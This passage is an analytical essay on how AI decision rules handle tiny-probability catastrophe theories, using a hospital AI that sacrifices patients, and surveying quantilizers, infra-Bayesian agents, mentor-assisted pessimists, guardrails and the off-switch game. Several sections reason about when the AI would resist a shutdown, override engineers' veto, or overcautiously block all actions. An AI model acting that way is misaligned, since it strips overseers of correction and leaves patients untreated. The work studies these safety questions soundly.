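In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes a rule that demands much less than maximising expected value. It forbids an agent from choosing a stochastically dominated option and allows any other. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. For example, a lottery ticket with a 20 per cent chance of winning £100 dominates one with a 10 per cent chance of the same prize.

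At first, neither of the hospital AI's options dominates the other. Letting the count rise gives a much better chance that nobody dies, while keeping it low gives a slightly better chance that at most 1,000 people die, because it rules out the disaster. The AI may therefore treat its patients in both cases.

Tarsney shows that the answer can change when the agent is uncertain how much value the world contains apart from its own choice. If this background uncertainty is independent of what the agent does and large enough, an option with a higher expected value comes to dominate, although this is harder when the advantage depends on a tiny probability of an extreme outcome. He hopes to keep most of the ordinary advice of expected value theory without its fanatical demands.

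Let t be any level of total value, measured in lives. For the register, keeping the count low dominates if, for every t, the chance that the background value lies between t and t + 1,000 is at most 2^-k times the chance that it lies between t and t + N. If the AI knows almost exactly how many lives the rest of the world contains, the condition fails. If its uncertainty spreads over a range much wider than N, the 1,000 lives are a small part of that range and the condition can hold.

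The result also depends on the shape of the uncertainty. Suppose the probability density peaks in the middle and falls exponentially on both sides, by a factor of e for every s lives. In both cases, keeping the count low then dominates once s reaches about 1,000 × 2^k, which is roughly 1 billion lives for k = 20 and 10^15 lives for k = 40. With a bell curve, keeping the count low never dominates, because the far tails are too thin.

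An AI that cared only about the patients in its own network might have a background uncertainty of a few thousand lives, so it would be free to treat them in both cases. But the hospital AI values every human life equally, and Tarsney argues that agents who care about the total value in the world can hardly avoid a large background uncertainty. He cites Bostrom's estimate that civilisation might eventually support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. If the AI's uncertainty is on that scale and has exponential tails, the rule requires it to let the patients die in both cases. If the false theory were a few bits longer (k = 23 for 8 billion lives, or k = 44 for 10^16), keeping the count low would have the lower expected value, and the AI could treat its patients. But larger stakes would reverse this. The AI would be free to treat its patients whatever the stakes only if k were at least 163.

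## Replacing the decision rule or adding a human check

When Tarsney's rule permits the hospital AI to treat its patients, it usually also permits the AI to let them die. Other proposals try to make the safe choice more likely, either by changing how the AI chooses an action or by giving a person the final decision. The test for each is the case with k = 20 and N = 8 billion, in which an expected-value maximiser expects 7,629 deaths if the count rises and accepts 1,000 deaths to prevent them.

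### Sampling from ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent that avoids extreme actions by choosing partly at random. She called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Designers choose a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability. It might reflect how often a human would take each action.
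2. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps the best actions, up to a fixed share q of the total probability, and discards the rest.
4. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Suppose 999 out of 1,000 human operators would answer the hospital's requests and let the count rise, while one would keep it low, perhaps after misreading a manual. The AI gives the top rank to keeping the count low, because it expects fewer deaths that way. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10 per cent of the base distribution. Keeping the count low accounts for 0.1 of those 10 percentage points and letting it rise accounts for the other 9.9, so the AI treats its patients with probability 0.99.

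The general formula in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives the same result. It divides the base probability of each action above the cut-off by q, and actions tied at the cut-off share the remaining probability. So neither an action's probability nor the expected value of any non-negative measure of harm can rise by more than a factor of 1/q. MIRI reports this bound as 10 times the base distribution's expected harm for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. On average, a randomly chosen operator causes one needless death (0.001 × 1,000) and the quantilizer causes ten.

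Taylor was mainly concerned with utility functions that leave something out, but the bound also covers false beliefs because it applies to actual deaths. Nor does the bound depend on N, because the AI uses expected utilities only to rank its actions. Once keeping the count low comes first, a larger predicted death toll does not increase the false theory's influence.

The result depends heavily on q. With q = 0.001, the top of the ranking contains only actions that keep the count low, so the AI lets its patients die every time. A quantilizer also gives little protection against dangers its operators don't know about. If a high count really did kill everyone and the operators didn't know this, the AI would still let the count rise 99 times out of 100.

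The forum post *when to use quantilization* explains why the agent must choose at random. Besides the explicit reward that designers write down, there may be an implicit reward for things they care about but forgot to mention. The post assumes that the implicit loss is small on average when people act as they usually do. An agent that always picks one action could still do badly, because that action might account for the whole loss. If implicit rewards are never positive, quantilizing earns the most explicit reward for a given limit on how far any action's probability may rise above its usual level.

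This guarantee fails if implicit rewards can be very good as well as very bad. Suppose half of the operators' usual actions secretly save a million people and the other half secretly kill a million. The operators do no harm on average, but a quantilizer that picked mostly from the second half would do great harm. Only an agent that copies the base distribution exactly would have a guarantee in that case.

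Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If the hospital AI makes a new choice each day with a 1 per cent chance of letting 1,000 patients die, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100 days. A disaster that requires ten bad choices in a row could become 10^10 times as likely as with human operators. Sampling a complete ten-day plan would reduce the factor to 10, but it would require a base distribution over plans.

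Taylor also identified a weakness that arises when ordinary actions have very high or very low expected utility. If every ordinary action affects some variable that a false theory connects to 10^16 lives, such theories determine the ranking, and the AI picks among the operators' usual actions for reasons unrelated to its patients. It might then be no more useful than an operator chosen at random.

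*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. For a hospital, it could come from records of what the operators do, but no such records exist for a task that people have never managed to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that limiting an AI's optimisation is worthwhile, because the limit restricts its planning on every task. That restriction seems acceptable to me for a hospital that people already run well, since the AI needs to be only somewhat better than its operators.

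### Preparing for the worst plausible theory

A worst-case rule needs no base distribution. The AI lists the theories it considers plausible, finds the worst result of each action under any of them, and picks the action whose worst result is least bad. For the register, the worst result of keeping the count low is 1,000 deaths and the worst result of letting it rise is 8 billion, so the AI keeps the count low and lets its patients die.

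Like a conservative world model, a worst-case rule ignores the false theory's low probability and so gives the theory more influence than expected value does. At k = 23, an expected-value maximiser treats its patients, but an AI using the worst-case rule sacrifices them. It would do the same at k = 1,000 if the list still included the theory. If the list also includes the mirror theory, on which everyone dies if the count stays low, both actions have the same worst result and the AI has no reason to prefer saving its patients.

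Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, uses worst cases more selectively. It is meant for agents that cannot represent the whole truth, like AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses left out protons. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open because it contains a set of probability distributions instead of just one. The set is called a credal set if it is closed and convex (roughly, if it includes its own boundary and every average of its members). *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* argues that an agent with no probabilities for the environments in such a set might as well choose the policy whose worst result across them is best.

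*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates the rule with a bet on whether a ball drawn from an urn is red. If a correct bet pays 100 and the agent knows only that the probability of red is between 0.4 and 0.6, it will pay at most 40 to bet either for or against red. An agent that put the probability at 0.5 would pay up to 50 for either bet.

When the outcome is deaths, the worst case is the highest probability in the range. With k = 23, the AI's single estimate gives 954 expected deaths if the count rises, so it treats its patients. If the AI allows for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, the worst case is 9,537 expected deaths, so it acts on the false theory and lets its patients die.

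Designers can also let an infra-Bayesian agent keep some ordinary probabilities. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, distinguish two ways to combine hypotheses. A classical mixture takes a weighted average of the hypotheses' results, while a Knightian mixture has no weights and uses the worst result. With k = 20, the patients die under both mixtures. A classical mixture of the two register theories gives 7,629 expected deaths, as before, and a Knightian mixture gives 8 billion.

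One advantage of the approach here is that general ignorance does no harm. Suppose the AI replaces its specific fear about the register with a hypothesis on which anything might happen, whatever it does. The worst case for both actions is then that everyone dies, so in a classical mixture this hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of each action and doesn't affect the choice. The AI decides by its remaining hypotheses and treats its patients. A specific false theory can still do harm, so designers would have to keep it out of the mixture.

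Observing the hospital doesn't remove the theory. An infra-Bayesian agent scales down a distribution that made the evidence improbable, and adds an offset for the value it would have received if the evidence had been different. The offset keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan. Both register theories assigned the same probability to everything the AI has seen, so the update affects them in the same way.

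Recent work has made the approach more practical without changing this result. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, derive limits on regret, the reward a learner loses by not knowing the right hypothesis from the start. Each of their models gives a convex set of distributions for each decision, and outcomes may follow whichever distribution in the set is worst for the learner. They leave open how much computation a learner needs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses this and counts a learner as efficient only if its running time is at most polynomial in the problem size and the number of rounds. These results concern learners that make many decisions and can make up for bad ones, whereas the hospital AI avoids the count because it believes there may be no next round.

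Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent of this kind, for simple decision problems with finitely many outcomes. In an environment with unweighted uncertainty, its worst-case regret was lower than that of ordinary learning agents. This is good evidence that the method does what its designers intend. But the hospital AI also does well in the worst case when it lets 1,000 patients die, so the result doesn't show that the method avoids such outcomes.

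### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a worst-case rule with a mentor, who might be a human. The agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at each step it does the following:

1. It takes its most probable world models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share, β.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value in those models. Cohen and Hutter call this value the pessimistic value.
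3. It picks a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value plus a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

Suppose the hospital AI's value is 1 if nobody dies and 0 if everyone does, and falls in proportion to the number of deaths. Besides the true and false theories, it considers the mirror theory, which is 21 bits longer than the truth. Both untrue theories predict that their disaster would happen at once and that all later rewards would be 0. The AI's choice then depends on β:

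| Share of belief covered (β) | Theories considered | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9999986 | True theory only | Treats its patients |
| 0.9999986 to 0.9999995 | True and false theories | Keeps the count low and almost never asks |
| Above 0.9999995 | True, false and mirror theories | Asks the mentor |

In the middle range, the AI rarely asks because 1,000 lives are a tiny share of 8 billion. Keeping the count low has a pessimistic value of 1 − 0.000000125, and a mentor who lets the count rise in the true world would get 1. The AI asks only if the random amount is smaller than this difference. If the amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the AI asks about once in 16 million decisions. Designers could choose a different distribution. If the amount were below one in a billion half the time, the AI would ask at about every second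 decision.

Above the middle range, every action might lead to a value of 0, so the AI asks a mentor. A mentor who knows about counters would answer the requests, and the count would pass the mark, which would refute the false theory. Having more false theories has made the AI safer, provided that they disagree with each other.

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let w be the prior probability of the true world model. Consider a twin of this model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Let c be the twin's prior probability divided by w. Then, with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w), the agent never causes the event for the first time, unless the mentor chooses the action that does so. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

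- The agent's world models include the true one.
- They also include every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and a program can detect the event within related limits. This ensures that they include the twin.
- The rewards the agent actually observes never fall below some fixed positive amount.

The false theory about the register is a twin of this kind. The theorem protects people from unknown catastrophes by making the agent take such theories seriously, and it applies equally to imaginary catastrophes. If w is 0.5 and c is 2^-20, then with β at about 0.999999995 the AI has at least a 99 per cent chance of never letting the count pass the mark on its own initiative. But leaving 1,000 patients to die would also be unprecedented, so the theorem covers that too. A sufficiently pessimistic AI would therefore avoid both actions and leave the decision to its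 mentor.

If the mentor's policy is among the agent's models of the mentor, Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. In one example, the agent does better than the mentor, who tosses a coin to choose between heads, with a reward of 1, and tails, with a reward of 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But the proof doesn't limit how long this learning might take, and an agent with a rich set of models would need far too much computation to run.

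Asking a mentor is the most promising of the worst-case proposals for the register, because the mentor can supply the test that the AI is too cautious to run. But it relies heavily on the mentor to recognise which unprecedented actions are safe. If a high count really were deadly and the mentor didn't know, asking would not prevent the disaster.

### Blocking actions that a plausible theory calls harmful

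The verifier in a Guaranteed Safe AI system needs an estimate of how likely an action is to cause harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study how to put an upper limit on that probability when nobody knows which theory is true. A guardrail program would then reject any action the agent proposed for which the limit was too high.

Some researchers compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the one who correctly predicts harm. Using the highest prediction of harm from any member is safe, but gives wild theories too much influence. The researchers propose using the highest prediction only from members whose theories are plausible enough.

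Suppose harm again means more than 100 deaths, so keeping the register's count low is certain to cause harm. With a threshold of one in 100,000, a guardrail that averages over the theories approves letting the count rise, as the verifier did. The more cautious methods can give a different answer.

One method picks the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted chance of harm. If the true theory predicts no chance of harm from letting the count rise, its product is 0 and the false theory's is about one in a million. The method therefore uses the false theory's prediction of certain harm, and the guardrail rejects the action. If the true theory instead allows an ordinary risk of one in 100,000, its product is larger and the method uses its prediction. Adding a small risk unrelated to the register therefore lowers the guardrail's estimate of harm from certain to one in 100,000.

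The proof for this method assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that no two theories predict the same distribution of observations. Under these assumptions, with enough data, the true theory's prediction of harm is no higher than the selected theory's. The register theories violate the second assumption if all the data come from times when the count was low.

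A stronger result drops both assumptions. It counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance that any plausible theory predicts.

This condition is hard to meet without including the false theory. If the true theory of the hospital took only 20 bits, its prior probability would be about one in a million, and for δ = 0.01, α would have to be below about one in 100 million. The false theory has about a millionth of the true theory's probability, so it belongs to the set, and the guardrail rejects letting the count rise. It also rejects keeping the count low, which is certain to kill 1,000 people. In Bengio and colleagues' experiment, an episode ends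 when the guardrail rejects every action. If the hospital AI stops, the requests go unanswered and the patients die.

Designers could first let the AI learn under supervision and then use its updated beliefs as a new prior. If the true theory now had a probability of nearly 1, they could set α at 0.005, which would exclude the false theory and let the AI treat its patients. But the same setting would exclude a real danger that seemed equally improbable. The guarantee holds only if α is small compared with the prior probability of whichever theory is true, so it would not cover that danger.

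The experiment shows the same trade-off in a small world. An agent collects rewards by choosing among ten actions, whose rewards depend on an unknown string of ten binary digits, and dies if a reward exceeds a certain level. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, a guardrail with α near 1 rejected few actions, and the agent often died. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. Intermediate settings performed about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

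Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among their open problems. They note that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large data set and still treat harmless actions as harmful, as the false theory about the register does. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

A guardrail that discarded every theory with an untested clause would lose some useful ones. For example, one theory might predict whether harm occurs, and another might predict whether anybody records it. The two agree as long as the recording system works. Keeping both can make the AI avoid interfering with the records, even if nobody has tampered with them before.

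### When the AI would accept a veto

A mentor or guardrail works only if the AI cooperates or cannot bypass it. An AI that expects a veto to cause thousands of deaths has a strong reason to prevent the veto. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studies when a robot would choose to leave a person in control. The robot does not know exactly what the person wants. It can carry out an action, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

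Let U be the value of the action to the person, with switching off worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision has expected value E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), the best the robot can do alone. Suppose the robot assigns a 60 per cent chance to the action being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance to it being worth −10. Acting alone has an expected value of 2. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because the person will stop the action if it is bad, so the robot gains by allowing a veto.

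The hospital AI is uncertain about the register but not about values, since its designers have proved that it values every life equally. It will accept a veto only if it thinks the engineers are likely to know whether the danger is real. Suppose the engineers always veto the plan to keep the count low if the register is harmless, and mistakenly veto it with probability e if the register is deadly. Waiting then leads to about 7,629 × e expected deaths, compared with 1,000 if the AI acts alone, so it accepts the veto only if e is below about 13 per cent.

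If the theory puts 10^16 lives at stake, the AI expects 9.5 billion deaths from letting the count rise. It would then accept a veto only if the engineers had less than about a one-in-ten-million chance of missing a real danger, and that limit shrinks as the imaginary disaster grows.

The engineers have no more evidence about high counts than the AI has. Engineers who veto the plan when the register is harmless would also veto it if the register were deadly, so e is close to 1. They are right to trust what they know about counters, but an AI with a fixed complexity prior has already taken that knowledge into account and still gives the false theory a one-in-a-million chance, so it learns nothing new about the register from their veto.

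Uncertainty about human wishes could still give the AI a reason to wait. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that people want it to ignore dangers less likely than one in 100,000. Keeping the count low is 1,000 lives worse than letting it rise if they do, and 6,629 lives better if they want the AI to maximise expected lives saved. Acting alone is worth about 2,815 lives on average, while waiting for people's decision is worth about 3,315 if they veto only what they really oppose. The AI would therefore accept a veto from people who know their own wishes, even if they know no more about the register than it does.

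This reason weakens as the AI becomes more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that people want it to maximise expected lives saved, waiting gains only ten lives, and the AI will act alone if the chance that they veto the plan by mistake is more than about one in 650. If it is completely sure, waiting gains nothing. Larger stakes have a similar effect, because a mistaken veto would lose more lives. If the AI is only 50 per cent sure that people want this and 10^16 lives are at stake, it would again wait only if the chance of a mistaken veto were below about one in ten million.

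The AI's estimate of these errors depends on its model of people, which may also be wrong. For example, it might learn from hospital records that tired staff dismiss 30 per cent of genuine alarms, and conclude that engineers make mistakes just as often when they consider a veto carefully. It would then override the engineers, even if they almost never make such mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that five statistics are enough to determine it, but the analysis doesn't guarantee that the robot will wait.

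An off switch would also be the wrong kind of control for this hospital. The game treats switching off as a neutral outcome, but if this AI stops, nobody answers the requests and the patients die. The count stays low, which its objective favours. The engineers need a way to make the AI answer requests, or a backup system that can take over. If the AI predicts that the backup will let the count rise, it then has an incentive to resist the switch.

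Designers could instead try to make obedience independent of the AI's other calculations. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as part of a game in which an AI helps a person whose preferences it has to learn. The AI should neither block a shutdown nor cause one, and should otherwise pursue its objectives effectively. Its preferences about shutdown should also be independent of its preferences about other actions. Non-Archimedean utilities let one kind of value outrank another, however much of the second is at stake.

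If the hospital AI ranked obeying a command above saving any number of lives, it would obey an order to answer requests whether the false theory predicted 8 billion deaths or 10^16. It would do so even if it was certain about human wishes and had a low opinion of human judgement. But this strict priority would make the AI fanatical about obedience. Suppose checking a command again would reduce the chance of misreading it from two in 10^20 to one in 10^20, and 1,000 patients would die during the delay. The AI would check again, because no number of lives could outweigh even a slightly greater chance of disobedience. To avoid this, designers would have to let the AI ignore very small chances of disobedience, which requires another threshold for improbable events.

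## Whether advanced AI systems will maximise expected value

The hospital AI lets its patients die because it multiplies each theory's probability by its stakes and acts on the total. An AI that made decisions differently might not have this problem. Some researchers have argued that any sufficiently capable agent will end up maximising expected value, whatever its designers intended. Others have begun to measure how far language models already do this.

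### The argument from sure losses

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. A trader can exploit these preferences with what philosophers call a money pump. The agent starts with an apple, and the trader swaps the apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for the original apple, collecting a penny each time. The agent loses three pence per round, or £3 after 100 rounds.

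The example comes from Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, which examines the claim that advanced AI will maximise expected value (or expected utility, as this literature calls it). The claim relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about an agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
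- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, but not if it is too low.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, as long as it gets the same thing otherwise.

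An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if its choices always maximise the expected value of some utility function. The agent can make these choices without calculating expected values.

Money pumps are supposed to complete the argument. An agent that violates an axiom is open to sure losses, and developers and competition will make advanced AI too competent to accept them, so advanced AI will behave as if it maximised expected value. Bales traces this reasoning to Stephen Omohundro and Yudkowsky.

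Even if the argument succeeds, it does not determine what happens to the patients, because the theorem allows any utility function, including one that gives no weight to deaths beyond the first million. But the argument counts against ignoring small probabilities. An AI that ignored every probability below one in a billion would rather save 1,000 people than one person, yet it would have no preference between a one-in-10-billion chance of each. That violates the independence axiom, so any pressure to satisfy the axioms would also be pressure to abandon this safeguard.

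### Why capable systems may not fit the argument

Bales thinks the argument fails, partly because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance of some disaster, however small. This agent may be wasting its money, but it lowers its risk in return, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss.

Bales suggests that an AI designed to promote wellbeing might behave like this if it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. Failing to maximise expected value in the ordinary sense would not make such an AI any safer in the hospital. If it regarded mass death as infinitely bad, it would let its patients die no matter how many bits longer the false theory was.

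Bales also doubts that competition removes every weakness of this kind. Companies compete fiercely, but their boards decide by majority vote, and three directors who each have consistent preferences can together prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies tolerate this because a money pump does harm only if somebody knows about the weakness and can use it. Swindlers usually have easier methods, such as giving false information. Satisfying the axioms also takes computing power, and developers might get more from the same effort by teaching an AI about finance.

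Another difficulty is that any behaviour fits some utility function. The agent that paid three pence to get its own apple back might have wanted a banana at first, then a carrot, then an apple. Researchers therefore can't predict anything from the claim that an AI maximises expected value unless they know what kind of utility function it has, and the argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

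Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects to the assumption of completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were merely indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but often it doesn't. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent the preferences of an agent with such a gap.

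A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering the agent the album for the egg, then the same egg minus a dollar for the album. The agent's preferences allow both swaps but require neither, so it can adopt a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it keeps the album. Thornley shows that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and plan ahead. The usual money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they may not work on this agent either.

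This seems a good reply to the claim that sure losses force an agent to have complete preferences, but its practical importance is less clear. An agent that gave up the egg for the album and then refuses the cheaper egg acts just like one that preferred the album all along, and each option it turns down further limits its later choices. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict behaviour.

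A weaker claim still stands, which is that training and competition push AI systems some way towards maximising expected value. Bales accepts a version of it, and Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a related claim against the researcher Rohin Shah. Experiments are needed to find out how far the push has gone.

### How well a utility function fits language models

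The largest of these experiments is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They repeated each question with the options reversed, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

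They then gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ turns the difference into a probability using a bell curve. If both spreads are 1 and x has an average utility one point higher, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models became larger. Cycles like the one with the fruit made up less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples in the largest models. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. This held even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with an election. But when Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models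 gave their highest-utility answer only a little over 60 per cent of the time, whereas a strict maximiser would always give it.

These results are good evidence that large models have fairly consistent stated preferences, but weaker evidence about the register, because those preferences don't count lives as the hospital AI does. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's utility for goods such as human lives often rises with the logarithm of their number. Suppose the badness of D deaths were ln(1 + D). Then 1,000 deaths would count as 6.9 and 8 billion as 22.8, about three times as bad. With k = 20, the false theory would add about 0.00002 to the badness of letting the count rise, and the AI would treat its patients.

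It would keep treating them until the theory predicted about 10^3,000,000 deaths. The experiment tested nothing close to that number, but a logarithm has no upper limit, so the numbers in Yudkowsky's original version of Pascal's mugging would still be large enough to make it stop.

### Gambles and long shots

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine models a choice between a guaranteed sum and a gamble with two equally likely results, for amounts between £0.20 and £12. Five of the models, including gpt-5.2 and grok-4.3, took the gamble in at least 94 per cent of the trials where its expected value was higher than the guaranteed sum, and in at most 10 per cent of those where it was lower. Others were less consistent. Llama-4-maverick took the gamble in 32 per cent of the trials where its expected value was higher and 23 per cent of those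 where it was lower.

When the two options had the same expected value, most models chose the certain sum. Losses influenced their choices less than they influence people's. By a standard estimate, people give a loss about 2.25 times the weight of an equal gain, while these models gave it between 0.88 and 1.59 times the weight.

The same experiment gives a reason to distrust any single measurement of a model's values, because a utility function derived from one kind of question may poorly predict answers to another. Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how good or bad each result would feel. When they asked about one amount of money at a time, the ratings barely depended on its size, and even small wins often scored near the maximum. When they gave two of the models all the amounts in one prompt, the ratings rose almost in proportion to the money.

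Fifty-fifty bets over a few pounds are also very different from a one-in-a-million chance of mass death. A closer test is the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if heads comes up on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds a dollar to the expected value, so the total is infinite, yet most people would pay only a few dollars to play.

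*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how much 28 models, released between December 2024 and April 2026, said they would pay. At the more random of two settings, 26 named a finite sum, and the median was $10. On this evidence, the models look as cautious as people.

The caution largely disappeared when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its expected value to $21. In this version, 26 of the 28 models bid in line with the expected value. They gave full weight to the possibility that the first heads comes on the twentieth toss, which has a probability of 2^-20, pays $1,048,576, and so contributes $1 of the $21. A complexity prior reduces the false theory's probability by the same factor, 2^-20, when k = 20.

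In another version, the prompt said that the player had $100 or $10,000. Huang and colleagues classed 13 of the 28 models as bidding nearly all of it, although the game pays $4 or less three times out of four. An expected-value maximiser would bid the same way on a game with infinite expected value. Telling the models to imagine they were human made some answers more human-like but left most unchanged.

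One explanation is that the models treat a question with an exact answer as a mathematics exercise and solve it. When there is no finite answer to calculate, they may repeat what people usually say. Huang and colleagues did not identify the cause, and none of their prompts involved a stranger making an implausible threat or a probability the model had to estimate itself. The game therefore shows that models can give tiny probabilities their full weight, but not that they would give in to Pascal's mugging or sacrifice patients over a register.

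Wording matters in other experiments too. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) compared five models' choices in scenarios described in words with their choices in a purely mathematical version, and suggests that models acquire human attitudes to risk from the language they learn. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports that decisions became unstable when verbal expressions of uncertainty replaced some numerical probabilities. Its numerical lotteries include a choice between a gamble worth $19 on average and one that pays a larger prize with 10 per cent probability and $5 otherwise. An expected-value maximiser should switch to the second gamble once its prize exceeds $145. Even that 10 per cent probability is about 100,000 times the probability of the false theory with k = 20.

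A model that tried to maximise expected value might also miscalculate it. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models on probability problems. The models averaged 96 per cent on standard exercises but only 59 per cent on counterintuitive ones, and misleading hints lowered performance by up to 34 per cent.

### Whether models act on what they state

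Most of these experiments record what a model says it would choose. To predict what it would do in charge of a hospital, researchers need to know whether its actions follow from its stated beliefs and preferences.

Some evidence suggests that advanced AI systems often maximise expected value. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of success at tasks and to decide which contracts to accept. Their decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, even where those estimates might be wrong. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of what they believe, especially in highly capable models.

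But acting on one's beliefs doesn't require maximising expected value. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a consistency test that also allows for agents that choose partly at random or prepare for the worst case. A model could pass such a test and still treat the patients.

Small language models can fail even simple tests of coherent decision-making. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, first asked six small models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. They then described the losses from acting needlessly and from failing to act, and asked for a decision. The models' decisions sometimes conflicted with the probabilities they had given. Those probabilities also changed after the losses were described, although the evidence about the event was the same.

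The hospital AI keeps probability and value separate, so higher stakes never change the probability it assigns to a disaster. A model that lets stakes affect its beliefs might reject the false theory because it sounds absurd, or give it more credence because so many people could die. Either would make its behaviour harder to predict.

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to keep their original belief and choose the action with the highest expected value. The models became much more consistent, including on subjects they had not trained on. This is an improvement for most decisions, but it also moves the models towards the hospital AI's rule. In the student example, the right choice is to intervene if the probability of dropping out is at least 9.1 per cent. For the register, with 8 billion lives at stake, keeping the count low has the higher expected value by the same formula if the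 probability of disaster is above one in eight million. A model that reported risks in whole percentages would therefore let its patients die if it put the risk at even 1 per cent, and would treat them only if it put the risk at 0.

### What training produces instead

Unlike the hospital AI, a trained language model has no explicit complexity prior, utility function or friendliness proof.

According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a language model learns probabilities for sequences of words. It does not list every program that might describe the hospital and halve a program's probability for each extra bit of length. The theory that a request counter can kill everyone may be short as a program, but people hardly ever write it, so a language model is unlikely to produce it. But a model can also give a false statement a high probability because people might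 plausibly write it. It might therefore exaggerate dangers that are common in films and news reports and overlook those that nobody discusses.

Developers then train the model with rewards. In the ideal case, the result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β)

where π_ref is the original model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, r is the reward for that answer, and β controls how far the new model can move from the original. Suppose the original model would keep the register's count low in one answer out of 1,000. If that answer earns an extra reward equal to β, its probability rises to about 0.3 per cent. If the extra reward is seven times β, it rises to about 52 per cent.

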